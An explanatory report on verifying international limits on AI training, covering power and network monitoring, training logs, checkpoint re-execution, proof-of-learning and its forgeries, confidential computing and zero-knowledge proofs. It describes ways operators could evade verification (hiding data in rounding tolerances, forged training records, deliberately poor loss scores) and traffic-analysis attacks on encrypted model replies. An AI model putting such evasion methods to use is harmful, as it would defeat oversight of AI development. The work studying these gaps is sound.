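Privacy is a harder problem than cost, because the records include what users wrote. Some AI companies offer customers a service that stores none of their data. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small users, letting large customers keep their own records, or storing only a sample that the verifier picks from the hashes. They also suggest deleting records after a few days if the verifier finds no discrepancy, but deletion would prevent later reanalysis.

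It is easy to check that a stored file matches its hash, but harder to show that the declared model produced the answers in the file. AI chips round their results, so doing the same calculations in a different order can change an answer slightly. If the facility tolerates small differences, an operator could hide information in them. For a site with 200,000 chips, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* puts the worst case at about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Re-running the model and requiring an exact match would prevent most of this leakage, and the paper cites software from DeepSeek as evidence that exact re-runs are becoming practical.

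The design also assumes that data can leave the cluster only through the gateways. Guards and inspectors would have to rule out hidden cables, radio transmitters and other routes. The gateways limit what an operator can hide in outgoing traffic much more than in incoming traffic.

Nobody has yet tested the whole system, but its parts are familiar. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to record trading. Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside links of a 200,000-chip site would cost $885,000 in materials, even if traffic were 100 times heavier than expected. That is about 0.01% of what such a site costs.

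The traffic inside a site is too large to store in full. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every link between units and having a switch randomly pick one link at a time. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would cost about 0.2% of the price of the chips and their equipment. A captured block of gradients is practically unique, so the verifier could check whether the declared training run would have produced it.

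Such taps would miss traffic on short copper cables, because optical splitters can't copy it. Some of Google's chips work in groups of more than 9,000, so a frontier training run could fit inside one group and send no traffic between groups. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has solved the general problem of matching captured traffic to the code an operator declared.

### Traffic volumes without the content

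If the gateway makes one hash for every fixed number of packets, the number of hashes shows how much traffic has passed. An agreement could provide for the release of these counts, along with the time and size of each transfer but none of its contents. Governments could then do some of their own analysis.

Inside a cluster, these counts would be strong evidence of training. Li and colleagues found that the traffic starts and stops at regular intervals, following the training cycle. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary cloud traffic, which is predictable overall but random from moment to moment.

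The amount of traffic also reveals the size of the model. When every chip holds the whole model, Li and colleagues give the traffic per chip in each step as

N × b × 2(d − 1) ÷ d,

where N is the number of parameters, b the bytes per number and d the number of copies. With 10 billion parameters, 2 bytes per number and 64 copies, each chip sends 39.4 gigabytes. An analyst who saw that figure and guessed 2 bytes could work back to 10 billion parameters. The number of copies hardly matters, because the fraction is close to 2 for any large run.

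In larger models, where several chips share each layer, the partial results those chips exchange make up more than 99% of traffic. But engineers try to keep that traffic inside individual machines. *MonkeyTree* (2026) calculates that gradients dominate the traffic that reaches the wider network, with 7.5 and 29.4 times the traffic between groups of layers for two well-known models. A tap between machines would therefore mostly pick up gradient traffic, which depends on model size.

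Traffic volumes could in principle even show whether a run had passed a compute threshold, which power readings cannot do well. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas in which gradient size depends on the number of parameters, and activation size depends on the number of tokens and the model's width. If the operator declared the width and the number format, an analyst could estimate both the number of parameters and the number of tokens per step.

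Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With a trillion parameters and 60 million tokens a step, that makes

6 × 10^12 × 6 × 10^7 = 3.6 × 10^20 operations per step,

so the run would pass 10^26 after about 278,000 steps. The estimate would be too high for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It would also fail if the chips compressed their gradients or exchanged them less often. The studies behind these formulas aimed to make training faster, so they don't show how well the method would work against an operator who wanted to mislead the verifier.

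A rival company would like to know these details. Releasing only one total per minute would hide some of them. A chip that sends 2.4 terabytes a minute could be training a model with 10 billion parameters at one step a second, or one with 60 billion at one step every six seconds. But a government that also had the site's power trace might find the step length there and work out the model's size.

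Detailed timing data from the outside links threatens users more than model developers. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recorded the size and timing of encrypted replies from 28 models and trained software to recognize questions about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of such conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that subject. Each of the three defenses they tested reduced the leak but did not end it.

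In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their software used only the encrypted traffic and identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It also identified which of six kinds of request was being made with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. A real eavesdropper would face a harder task, because the software only had to choose among models and kinds of request it already knew.

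Both experiments used traffic from one conversation at a time. A traffic total for the whole site would hide individual users, since an answer of 500 tokens adds about 100 kilobytes to the 2.4 terabytes that a busy 100,000-chip site might send in a minute. Like power readings, site totals would still reveal changes in demand to competitors.

Governments could compare those totals with the site's power use. If a site drew 100 megawatts around the clock but sent out a hundredth of the traffic expected from a busy service, most of its chips were probably not serving users. They could have been training a model, producing training data or running a scientific simulation, and the operator would have to explain which.

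## Training logs and model checkpoints

When a data center's power use and network traffic don't match, the operator's own records should show what the chips were doing. A training log is the record of a training run, including its settings, errors and loss over time. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the text it is learning from, so it falls as training goes on. The operator also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model that often include whatever the software needs to resume training. These records describe the training directly, unlike power and traffic data, but the operator writes them, so a verifier needs a way to test them.

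### What a log contains

Engineers keep logs mainly to find out what went wrong. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model trained on 992 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours.

| Part of the log | What a verifier can use it for | What it tells a competitor |
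|---|---|---|
| Settings, such as model size, batch size and number format | Calculating the operations in each step | The model's design and training recipe |
| Data order (which examples went into which batch) | Repeating part of the run, or looking for forbidden data | The sources of the data and their proportions |
| Loss at each step | Checking that the run progressed as expected | How well the recipe works |
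| Failures and restarts | Explaining drops in power use | How reliable the site is |
| Chip-hours | Checking how much time was left for other work | The approximate cost of the run |

An outsider can do a basic check with very few of these figures. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that comes to

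6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the speed Meta measured, that is enough for 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The difference is about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, which restarts, tests and later stages of training could easily explain. But it is more than six times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a single training run. Under that limit, the developer would have to account for the difference item by item in the log.

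An operator could also invent figures that agree with one another. Failure times would be harder to invent, because power use drops when thousands of chips stop. A government could check the list of failures against the local utility's record of the site's power use over time. A match would show that the log belongs to that site and that month, but not that the chips were training the declared model.

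The most sensitive part of the log is probably the data order. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the balance may be different for frontier models. If it is similar, a company would lose more by revealing its data than its model's design.

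### Projects that publish everything

A few developers publish the whole record. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with their training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, including thousands of checkpoints for OLMo 2. The institute's software can show which pieces of text went into a given batch. The Swiss developers of Apertus, the model trained on the Alps supercomputer, have released their code, checkpoints and data preparation scripts.

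Anyone can calculate how much compute these runs used from the parameter and token counts. The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which works out to 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10^24. Both are far below the 10^26 threshold but above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

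Outsiders can also test the records by rerunning training steps. A batch for the largest OLMo 2 model holds about 8 million tokens, so 1,000 steps take about 1.6 × 10^21 operations. A university with 100 H100-class chips could repeat them in about 11 hours. The institute's signature would add little to such a test, because anyone who doubts a checkpoint can recompute it. A release like this is raw data by the definition used here, and it allows more independent analysis than any other record of AI training.

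These developers can be this open because their funding does not depend on selling access to a better model than their rivals have. Public money pays for Apertus, and grants and donations support the Allen Institute. Both projects exist partly so that other researchers can study the results. Their models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones, so competitors gain little from copying them.

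A commercial developer that discloses its training data risks legal claims as well as its lead over competitors. A list of the data can serve as evidence in a copyright case, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Many companies release a model's final parameters, which lets others test the model. But others can't repeat the training without the data and the earlier checkpoints, and they can't work out the number of training tokens from the parameters.

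### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI released a small part of its internal records on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), includes a chart of how well the company's base models predict a fixed set of text. A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Pachocki acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged shared safety standards more urgent.

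The chart uses log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and finds its negative natural logarithm. The tester then averages these values. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity would be

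(0.11 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 3 = 0.73.

A perfect prediction would score zero. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects major new capabilities when models reach a score of 0.68 to 0.70. A model at 0.69 gives the correct next token a probability of about 50% on average (geometric mean). Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

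OpenAI processed the record heavily before anyone outside the company saw it. The company chose text from its own codebase and kept it out of training. It divided the text into tokens, ran each model on them and averaged the results into one number per model. On the scale of satellite data levels, the resulting chart is close to level 4, the results of combined analysis. It contains none of the losses that OpenAI's engineers recorded step by step during training.

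### What METR could calculate

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published their own analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They used OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. They fitted two straight lines, with a break in February 2026, and left out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more from February to November 2026 than in the previous three years combined.

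Anyone with the chart can repeat or change this calculation. The result depends on where they place the break and which models they include. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR puts the range at four to ten times, depending on the fit.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information is largely enough to explain it. On this account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problem, applied the research it had accumulated all at once and trained several larger models in quick succession. The jump would then be a one-time catch-up, and the pace should slow again. gw offers this as a baseline that other explanations have to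 beat, not as a certainty.

An outsider used the same figures to defend a different interpretation, which is a modest form of independent analysis. But nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question from the chart, because it doesn't show how much computing went into each model. Raschka wished for a version plotted against training operations. The catch-up account would look stronger if the later models used far more computing, but if they used about the same amount, better methods or data would have to explain most of the decline. A verifier would need the same missing figures to enforce a compute threshold.

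Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and published on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens that are each harder to predict. Without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the later acceleration would look larger. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

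OpenAI could answer some of these doubts without publishing its code. It could release a hash of the test text, to show that later measurements use the same text. It could also release each model's loss on each token, without the tokens themselves. For a million tokens and 13 models, at 4 bytes per value, the losses would take up 52 megabytes. Analysts could then calculate the margin of error and see whether a few passages account for most of the change. They still couldn't check whether the training data included similar code.

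### Comparing one company's loss with another's

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, noting that AI companies rarely share such data. But an outsider can't put the two curves on the same scale. Techkoll reports that the curves use different test data, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token.

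Suppose one model's tokenizer divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and the model's loss averages 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. A second model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 1,200 tokens has the same total loss, so its average is 0.67. The difference of 0.13 equals about ten months of OpenAI's recent progress, or six years at its earlier pace. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion but not the effect of training data, since a company that trains on more code will usually do better on a test made of code. For this reason, Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss on a fixed dataset.

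Loss also doesn't reflect all of a model's training. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts its parameters to favor successful attempts. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is much more capable. A limit based only on pretraining loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

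A reported loss could be misleading even if the company calculated it correctly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build a capable model that scores badly on purpose. They still support a limit, but think it would need either good faith or auditors who read the training algorithms and datasets. Those auditors might also have to train the model a little further to find out what it can do, so checking one number per model could require access to most of what the company keeps secret.

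### The size and value of a checkpoint

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Resuming training normally requires more data. A common method also stores three 4-byte numbers for each parameter: a more precise copy and two running averages of past gradients. These add 12 terabytes, for a total of 14. The hash of a checkpoint takes up 32 bytes, whatever the model's size.

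Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than storage, because a government that receives a checkpoint has the model itself. A seismogram, by contrast, shows that a bomb went off without giving anyone the bomb. Anyone who has the 2-terabyte checkpoint file and knows the model's design can run the model, study it or train it further for a new purpose. A single 100-gigabit-per-second link running at full speed could carry the file out of a building in under three minutes.

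A government could learn little about compliance with a compute threshold from one checkpoint. It could count the parameters, but it would have to guess how many tokens the model was trained on. It would need at least two checkpoints and a record of the training between them to test whether the declared training took place.

### Running part of the training again

Re-execution means running part of a declared computation again to see whether it gives the declared result. For a training run, it could work as follows:

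1. Before training starts, the operator sends the verifier hashes of the code, the settings and the training data in order.
2. During the run, the operator saves a full checkpoint at regular intervals and sends its hash immediately.
3. The verifier later picks an interval at random.
4. The operator supplies the checkpoint from the start of that interval, along with the code and data, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
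5. The verifier repeats the training steps and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end of the interval.

Each checkpoint ends one interval and begins the next, so a false checkpoint would have to be consistent with the training in both intervals. The hashes keep the operator from changing a checkpoint after learning which interval the verifier has chosen.

The operator also has to decide how often to save a checkpoint. The table uses the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, which needs 278,000 steps of 3.6 × 10^20 operations each to reach the 10^26 threshold. The table assumes 14 terabytes per checkpoint, €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, and a verifier with 1,000 H100-class chips.

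| Steps between checkpoints | Storage for the whole run | Cost of the drives | Time to repeat one interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 petabytes | €70,000 | 10 days |
| 100 | 39 petabytes | €700,000 | 25 hours |
| 10 | 390 petabytes | €7 million | 2.5 hours |

Frequent checkpoints reduce the computing needed for each test. If 1% of the intervals between checkpoints were false, about 300 random tests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With ten steps per interval, these tests would occupy 1,000 chips for a month and use about 1% as much computing as the original run. The burden on the operator would be considerable, because 100,000 chips would complete ten steps every 90 seconds and the operator would have to save 14 terabytes each time.

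A verifier can also use re-execution to check whether the operator exaggerated how long the work took. Suppose the operator declares that each chip did 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, when it actually did 4 × 10^14. The declared run would then have needed only three-quarters of the declared time. Over a month on 100,000 chips, the operator could use the remaining time for 2.6 × 10^25 hidden operations, even if every checkpoint was genuine. The verifier could detect this by timing the repeated work on the same kind of chip, connected in the same way.

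Repeating the declared work will not uncover a second training run that the operator left out of its records. The verifier also needs compute accounting to find one. Baker and colleagues would use outside sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much work there should be in total.

Reinforcement learning complicates the procedure because the model produces much of its own training material. The operator can save the model's answers as data, but the verifier would also have to confirm that the declared model generated them. If the model was using other programs or searching the web, the original conditions may no longer exist. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but accept that future agreements may have to cover later stages.

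### Why two honest runs can differ

Rounding can change the result when a training run is repeated, just as it can change a model's answers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

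AI chips round as they add thousands of partial results, and the order of addition can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Two runs of the same training can therefore end a step with slightly different parameters. The next step starts from those parameters, so the runs drift apart. Changing the type or number of chips can have the same effect. The hashes of the final checkpoints then don't match, even if the operator was honest.

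A verifier can't use similar performance to confirm that a particular computation took place, because many different computations can produce models that perform about equally well. For example, the Allen Institute trained the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on both AMD and NVIDIA chips, with slightly different batch sizes, and the two versions did almost equally well on the institute's tests.

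The verifier could compare the parameters and accept small differences, but a cheater could then look for false records that stay within the tolerance. The alternative is to control the order of the calculations so that honest runs match exactly. Google did this for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters described in 2022. When its engineers restarted training from a checkpoint, they got exactly the same results as before.

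The PaLM run also shows why the log has to be complete. The loss jumped upward about 20 times during training. Each time, the engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped a few hundred batches of data. A verifier who repeated the run in the original data order, unaware of these changes, would get a different model and might wrongly accuse the company.

### From proof-of-learning to exact reruns

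This way of testing training came from work on model theft. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, proposed a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they had trained it. A thief might have the final parameters, but only the owner should have the intermediate checkpoints and the data used to train from one to the next. The verifier repeated selected intervals of training, mainly those where the parameters had changed most, and accepted a result within a set distance of the recorded checkpoint. The team argued from experiments with image classifiers that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

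Other researchers soon refuted this. A 2022 paper described forged records that took less computation to produce than an honest training run. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), by several members of the original team, described forgeries that took even less computation and worked under a range of verification settings. It concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works.

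Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to arms control in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his design, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters they are working on. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the operator must produce a training record that explains each fingerprint. A fingerprint without a matching record would point to an undeclared run, which the original scheme could not detect. The design depends on chips whose built-in software the operator cannot alter.

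In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud then looked for tests that need less computation, and introduced the term "proof-of-training-data". A model briefly memorizes the text it has just trained on, which makes its loss on that text unusually low. The verifier can look for this effect in the saved checkpoints using only forward passes, which take a third of the operations of full training. The operator also has to commit in advance to the random numbers that the run will use. In experiments, these checks caught all the forgeries then known from the work on proof-of-learning, but small amounts of undeclared data remained difficult to detect.

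*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), by Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, returned to the problem of numerical differences. The trainer calculated with extra precision and recorded how it rounded values that another chip might round differently. An auditor with a different type of NVIDIA chip could then use that record to get an identical model. The largest model they tested had 117 million parameters, about 1/8,500 as many as the trillion-parameter example.

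*Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, fixes the order of calculations in software and uses this to settle disputes. If two parties run the same training and get different results, they compare hashes of their intermediate states at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run of 278,000 steps, they would need at most 19 comparisons to find the first step where they differ. A referee would then repeat only the disputed calculation. Two rival governments could use such a method without first agreeing on whose computers to trust, provided both were allowed to run the training.

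Exact reruns remove the tolerance that some forgeries relied on, but the code and data could still be deceptive. An operator might write a program that runs exactly as declared but is designed to make forbidden work look permitted. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code and data among the unsolved problems. Someone therefore has to read the code and data and understand their purpose, as well as rerun the program.

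### What the operator would have to hand over

Operators could safely give other governments the hashes of their checkpoints, and perhaps the chip-hours and failure times. With these, each government could add up the declared work, compare the failures with power records and later confirm that nobody had replaced a checkpoint. But it would still depend on the operator's account of the run and could not tell whether the hashed files came from real training.

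To check whether the operator has falsified part of a training run, the verifier would need a checkpoint, the code and the data for at least one interval. Even one interval could reveal the model, because a checkpoint from near the end of the run is almost as good as the finished model. The verifier can't promise to choose only early intervals, since the operator could then falsify the late ones. If the verifier chooses 300 intervals at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one comes from the last 1% of the run.

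Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-resistant processor, mounted beside each AI chip, that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. They think one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. The snapshots would make it much harder for the operator to fake a checkpoint, but they would not remove the need for secrecy, because a snapshot of the parameters is as sensitive as the operator's own copy.

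The *Summary* from MIRI, where Scher and Thiergart work, therefore recommends looking for methods that don't expose the code, parameters or training data. One approach is to repeat the work inside a protected facility, as in the gateway proposal. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the operator show mathematically, without revealing the model, that the training took place as declared.

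## Analysis of data that stay in a protected site

A government can analyze a record without receiving a copy if its analysts or software work where the data are held and only an agreed result leaves the site. Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code this way, in tightly controlled rooms. Guards, locked hardware or mathematical methods could keep records of AI training on site, and each option requires governments to trust something different.

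### A cluster with two sets of guards

Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center", which the operator and the verifier would build, inspect and guard together, preferably in a third country. Nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed.

The operator would bring checkpoints, code, training data or sensor recordings, and the verifier would bring its tests. Computers at the site would check that the operator's files matched hashes it had provided earlier. They would then run the tests, for example by repeating part of a training run, and release the results. Couriers could deliver the encrypted files and the decryption keys separately, so the site would not need a network connection.

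Human analysts could work there too, but guards can't wipe a person's memory as they can a computer's. Harack and colleagues would therefore let each analyst send out only one bit per judgment, such as "complies" or "does not comply". A flag visible to both sides from outside would be enough to send it. Analysts who had seen sensitive material might have to stay out of government and AI company jobs for years afterwards.

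The computing is affordable. The 300 repeated intervals in the earlier training example would take 1,000 H100-class chips about a month. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million, not including the building and guards.

Security is a bigger obstacle. Harack and colleagues write that the main security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that letting two rivals inspect the building makes these problems harder to solve. Baker and colleagues list small "trusted clusters" among the infrastructure that still has to be built. Both sides would depend on their guards and hardware inspections. The host country might also seize the building, so each side might keep the right to destroy everything in it that stores data. A third government would have to accept the two sides' account of what happened inside, unless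 it had guards there too.

### Chips that lock out their owner

In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A check could work like this:

1. The operator and a foreign government agree on a program.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a hash of it, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both sides check the signature, then send their encrypted data to the protected memory.
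4. The program runs and releases only the agreed result, with the chip's signature.

The operator's model and the government's private test questions can then be on the same chip without either side seeing the other's.

Confidential computing slows processing only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that language models on H100 chips processed 4% to 8% less text in a given time. The bigger drawback is that it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A manufacturer that kept copies of the signing keys, or a government that forced it to hand them over, could sign false results.

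Anyone with physical access to the machine is a threat too. In the *TEE.fail* attack, published in October 2025, American researchers tapped a server's memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from the server's processors and could then fake the evidence that work had run on a protected NVIDIA chip. An operator has this access to its own machines, so confidential computing is more convincing inside a guarded cluster, where it adds a second barrier. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* instead proposes controlling how information moves, to avoid relying on mutually trusted chips.

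### Proving a computation without showing it

To make a zero-knowledge proof, the operator publishes a hash of its model's parameters, runs the model and records every intermediate result. Software turns the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that the hidden numbers satisfy them. Any government can check the proof on its own computer, without relying on a trusted chip.

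Checking can be quick because a random test catches most errors. Suppose an operator has to multiply two tables of numbers:

| A | B | Correct product | Operator's false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 | 43, 51 |

The verifier picks two random numbers as weights for the columns, say 1 and 1. Multiplying B by these weights gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by that result gives 41 and 93. But the rows of the false answer add up to 41 and 94, so the verifier finds the error without multiplying A by B. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 10^12 multiplications, while the test takes only 3 × 10^8. Practical proof systems use similar random tests and add masking so that the verifier never sees the numbers.

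Producing the proof takes far more computation than checking it. *zkLLM* (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one text correctly. *zkGPT* (2025) cut the time for GPT-2, which is about a hundredth of that size, to under 25 seconds. Training is even harder to prove. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 278,000 steps in the earlier trillion-parameter example would take almost eight years, even for a model 1/100,000 the size.

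Harack and colleagues judged such proofs impractical at scale in 2025, but said dramatic progress could make them the best approach to many questions. Most of these proof systems also calculate with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proof describes a close approximation of the model. Governments would have to trust the proof software, but they could examine it themselves.

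### Computing on data that nobody can read

Several parties can also calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. For example, a power meter could split the number 37 into three shares. It would pick two random numbers below 100, such as 81 and 45, and choose a third, 11, so that the total ends in 37. It would then send one share to the operator and one to each of two governments. Any two of them could combine their shares and still learn nothing about the number.

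If the meter splits 25 into 60, 8 and 57, each party can add its own two shares to get 141, 53 and 68. These sums total 262, whose last two digits, 62, are the sum of 37 and 25. Multiplication takes more work because the parties have to exchange messages.

Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a single computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Both methods are slow for AI models. Using homomorphic encryption, *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) took about ten minutes on one GPU to run 128 tokens through BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters.

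A power trace is much easier to handle. The detector described earlier reduces each five-minute window to 828 rhythm strengths. Calculating them takes mostly additions with fixed weights, plus about two multiplications per strength, or 477,000 a day. That is less than 1% of the multiplications BERT-base needs for one token. The rest of the search uses comparisons, which take more computation, but so few that three governments could probably run the search every day.

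The operator's data are protected as long as it keeps its own share secret, whatever the governments do. The governments have to trust the meter that made the shares, and they need a version of the method that detects cheating, which takes more computation. Any party can also block the result by refusing to take part.

### A correct answer from incomplete data

An article in Lawfare explains that these techniques can make one side certain "the correct code was run against the correct data". But the mathematics guarantees only that the code ran on the data behind the published hash. An operator that runs 40 jobs and publishes hashes for only 39 can still produce valid proofs for all 39.

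Suppose a site with 100,000 chips proves what its chips did for 60 million chip-hours in a month. The month has 72 million, so 12 million remain unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the chips could have done

12 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.7 × 10^25 operations

in that time. This is about a sixth of the 10^26 threshold, but 17 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. To notice the gap, a government needs a trustworthy count of the chips and some outside evidence, such as power readings, that they were not idle. It also needs to know that there are no undeclared sites.

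A valid proof can also start from false readings. If the operator puts the meter on the wrong cable, every government will calculate the same wrong answer.

### One agreed program or several rival ones

If all governments agree on one program, each can study the code and practice with it on its own chips. But they all receive the same result, including any error caused by a mistake in the program, so their agreement on the result adds no confidence. A government that disagrees can object to the method but can't show what another method would have found.

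Letting rival governments each run their own programs on the same protected data would preserve more of the seismic network's benefits. One government could search for eleven-second training steps while another compared the failures in a training log with drops in power. A government could also reanalyze old recordings with a new method, as Gargiulo and Kulp did when they added a test for disguised training.

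However, its analysts couldn't see the data, so they couldn't plot it, notice an odd feature and follow it up. They could develop their programs on public recordings first, but those might differ from the site's data in ways the analysts would never see.

Disagreements would also be hard to settle. The four centers that disagreed in the 1991 seismic test could compare their lists and go back to the waveforms. But if one national program reports training at a protected site and another doesn't, the two governments have only two contradictory bits, and explaining the difference would require releasing more data.

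More programs also mean more false alarms. If each of ten programs wrongly reports a violation at an honest site once in a thousand days, and their errors are independent, there will be a false alarm about one day in a hundred. A government could also submit a program that always reports a violation. To discourage this, each government could publish a hash of its program before the run and show the code to agreed reviewers if the program reports a violation.

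An operator who can read a program may learn how to evade it. But if the operator can't read it, the program's single bit of output might reveal a model parameter instead of whether the operator complied. Harack and colleagues suggest that the operator could test the hidden parts of a program inside the protected system before allowing it to run. These tests would catch crude attempts to leak information more easily than a program that misbehaves only on rare data.

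### How answers leak secrets

A "yes" or "no" answer carries at most one bit, but ten well-chosen questions can place the size of a model in one of 1,024 bands. Two totals that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret together. If a government learns the energy used by all 40 jobs at a site, and then the energy used by all except job 17, it can subtract to get the figure for job 17.

Longer outputs can carry much more.

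| Output | Most it could carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| A number from 0 to 999 | 10 bits |
| The 828 rhythm strengths, at 16 bits each | 13,248 bits |
| A report of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 24,000 bits |
| A one-megabyte chart | 8 million bits |

Most reports would reveal far less than the maximum, but the operator can't be sure that any particular report does. An analyst could hide a bit in the choice between "large" and "big", or in the last digit of a measurement. A modern encryption key has 256 bits, so if a rival had copied an encrypted model on its way to the site, 32 characters of output could be enough to unlock it. When an answer arrives can also carry information, so results should come out on a fixed schedule.

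The usual defenses are to allow only a few questions, round the answers or add random noise. Each weakens the analysis, particularly near a legal threshold. The operator also has to count the answers given to all governments together, in case they pool what they learn. One agreed program that releases one bit a day would release 365 bits a year. If 50 governments each ran such a program, the total could reach 18,250 bits a year.

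### Who would hold the data

Baker and colleagues, writing for the American research organization RAND, describe six layers of verification. Three use machines: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. In these layers, analysis would take place confidentially, on the chips or in trusted clusters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own. A government that doubted the machines' results could turn to its own intelligence, though other countries would find those conclusions harder to check. Baker and colleagues expect the three machine-based layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

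In the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, the operator keeps its data and the verifier holds hashes of them. The data move to a neutral data center only for testing. The report does not specify whether the verifier is another state or an international body. It estimates that states could verify rules on data center computing after five years of serious effort.

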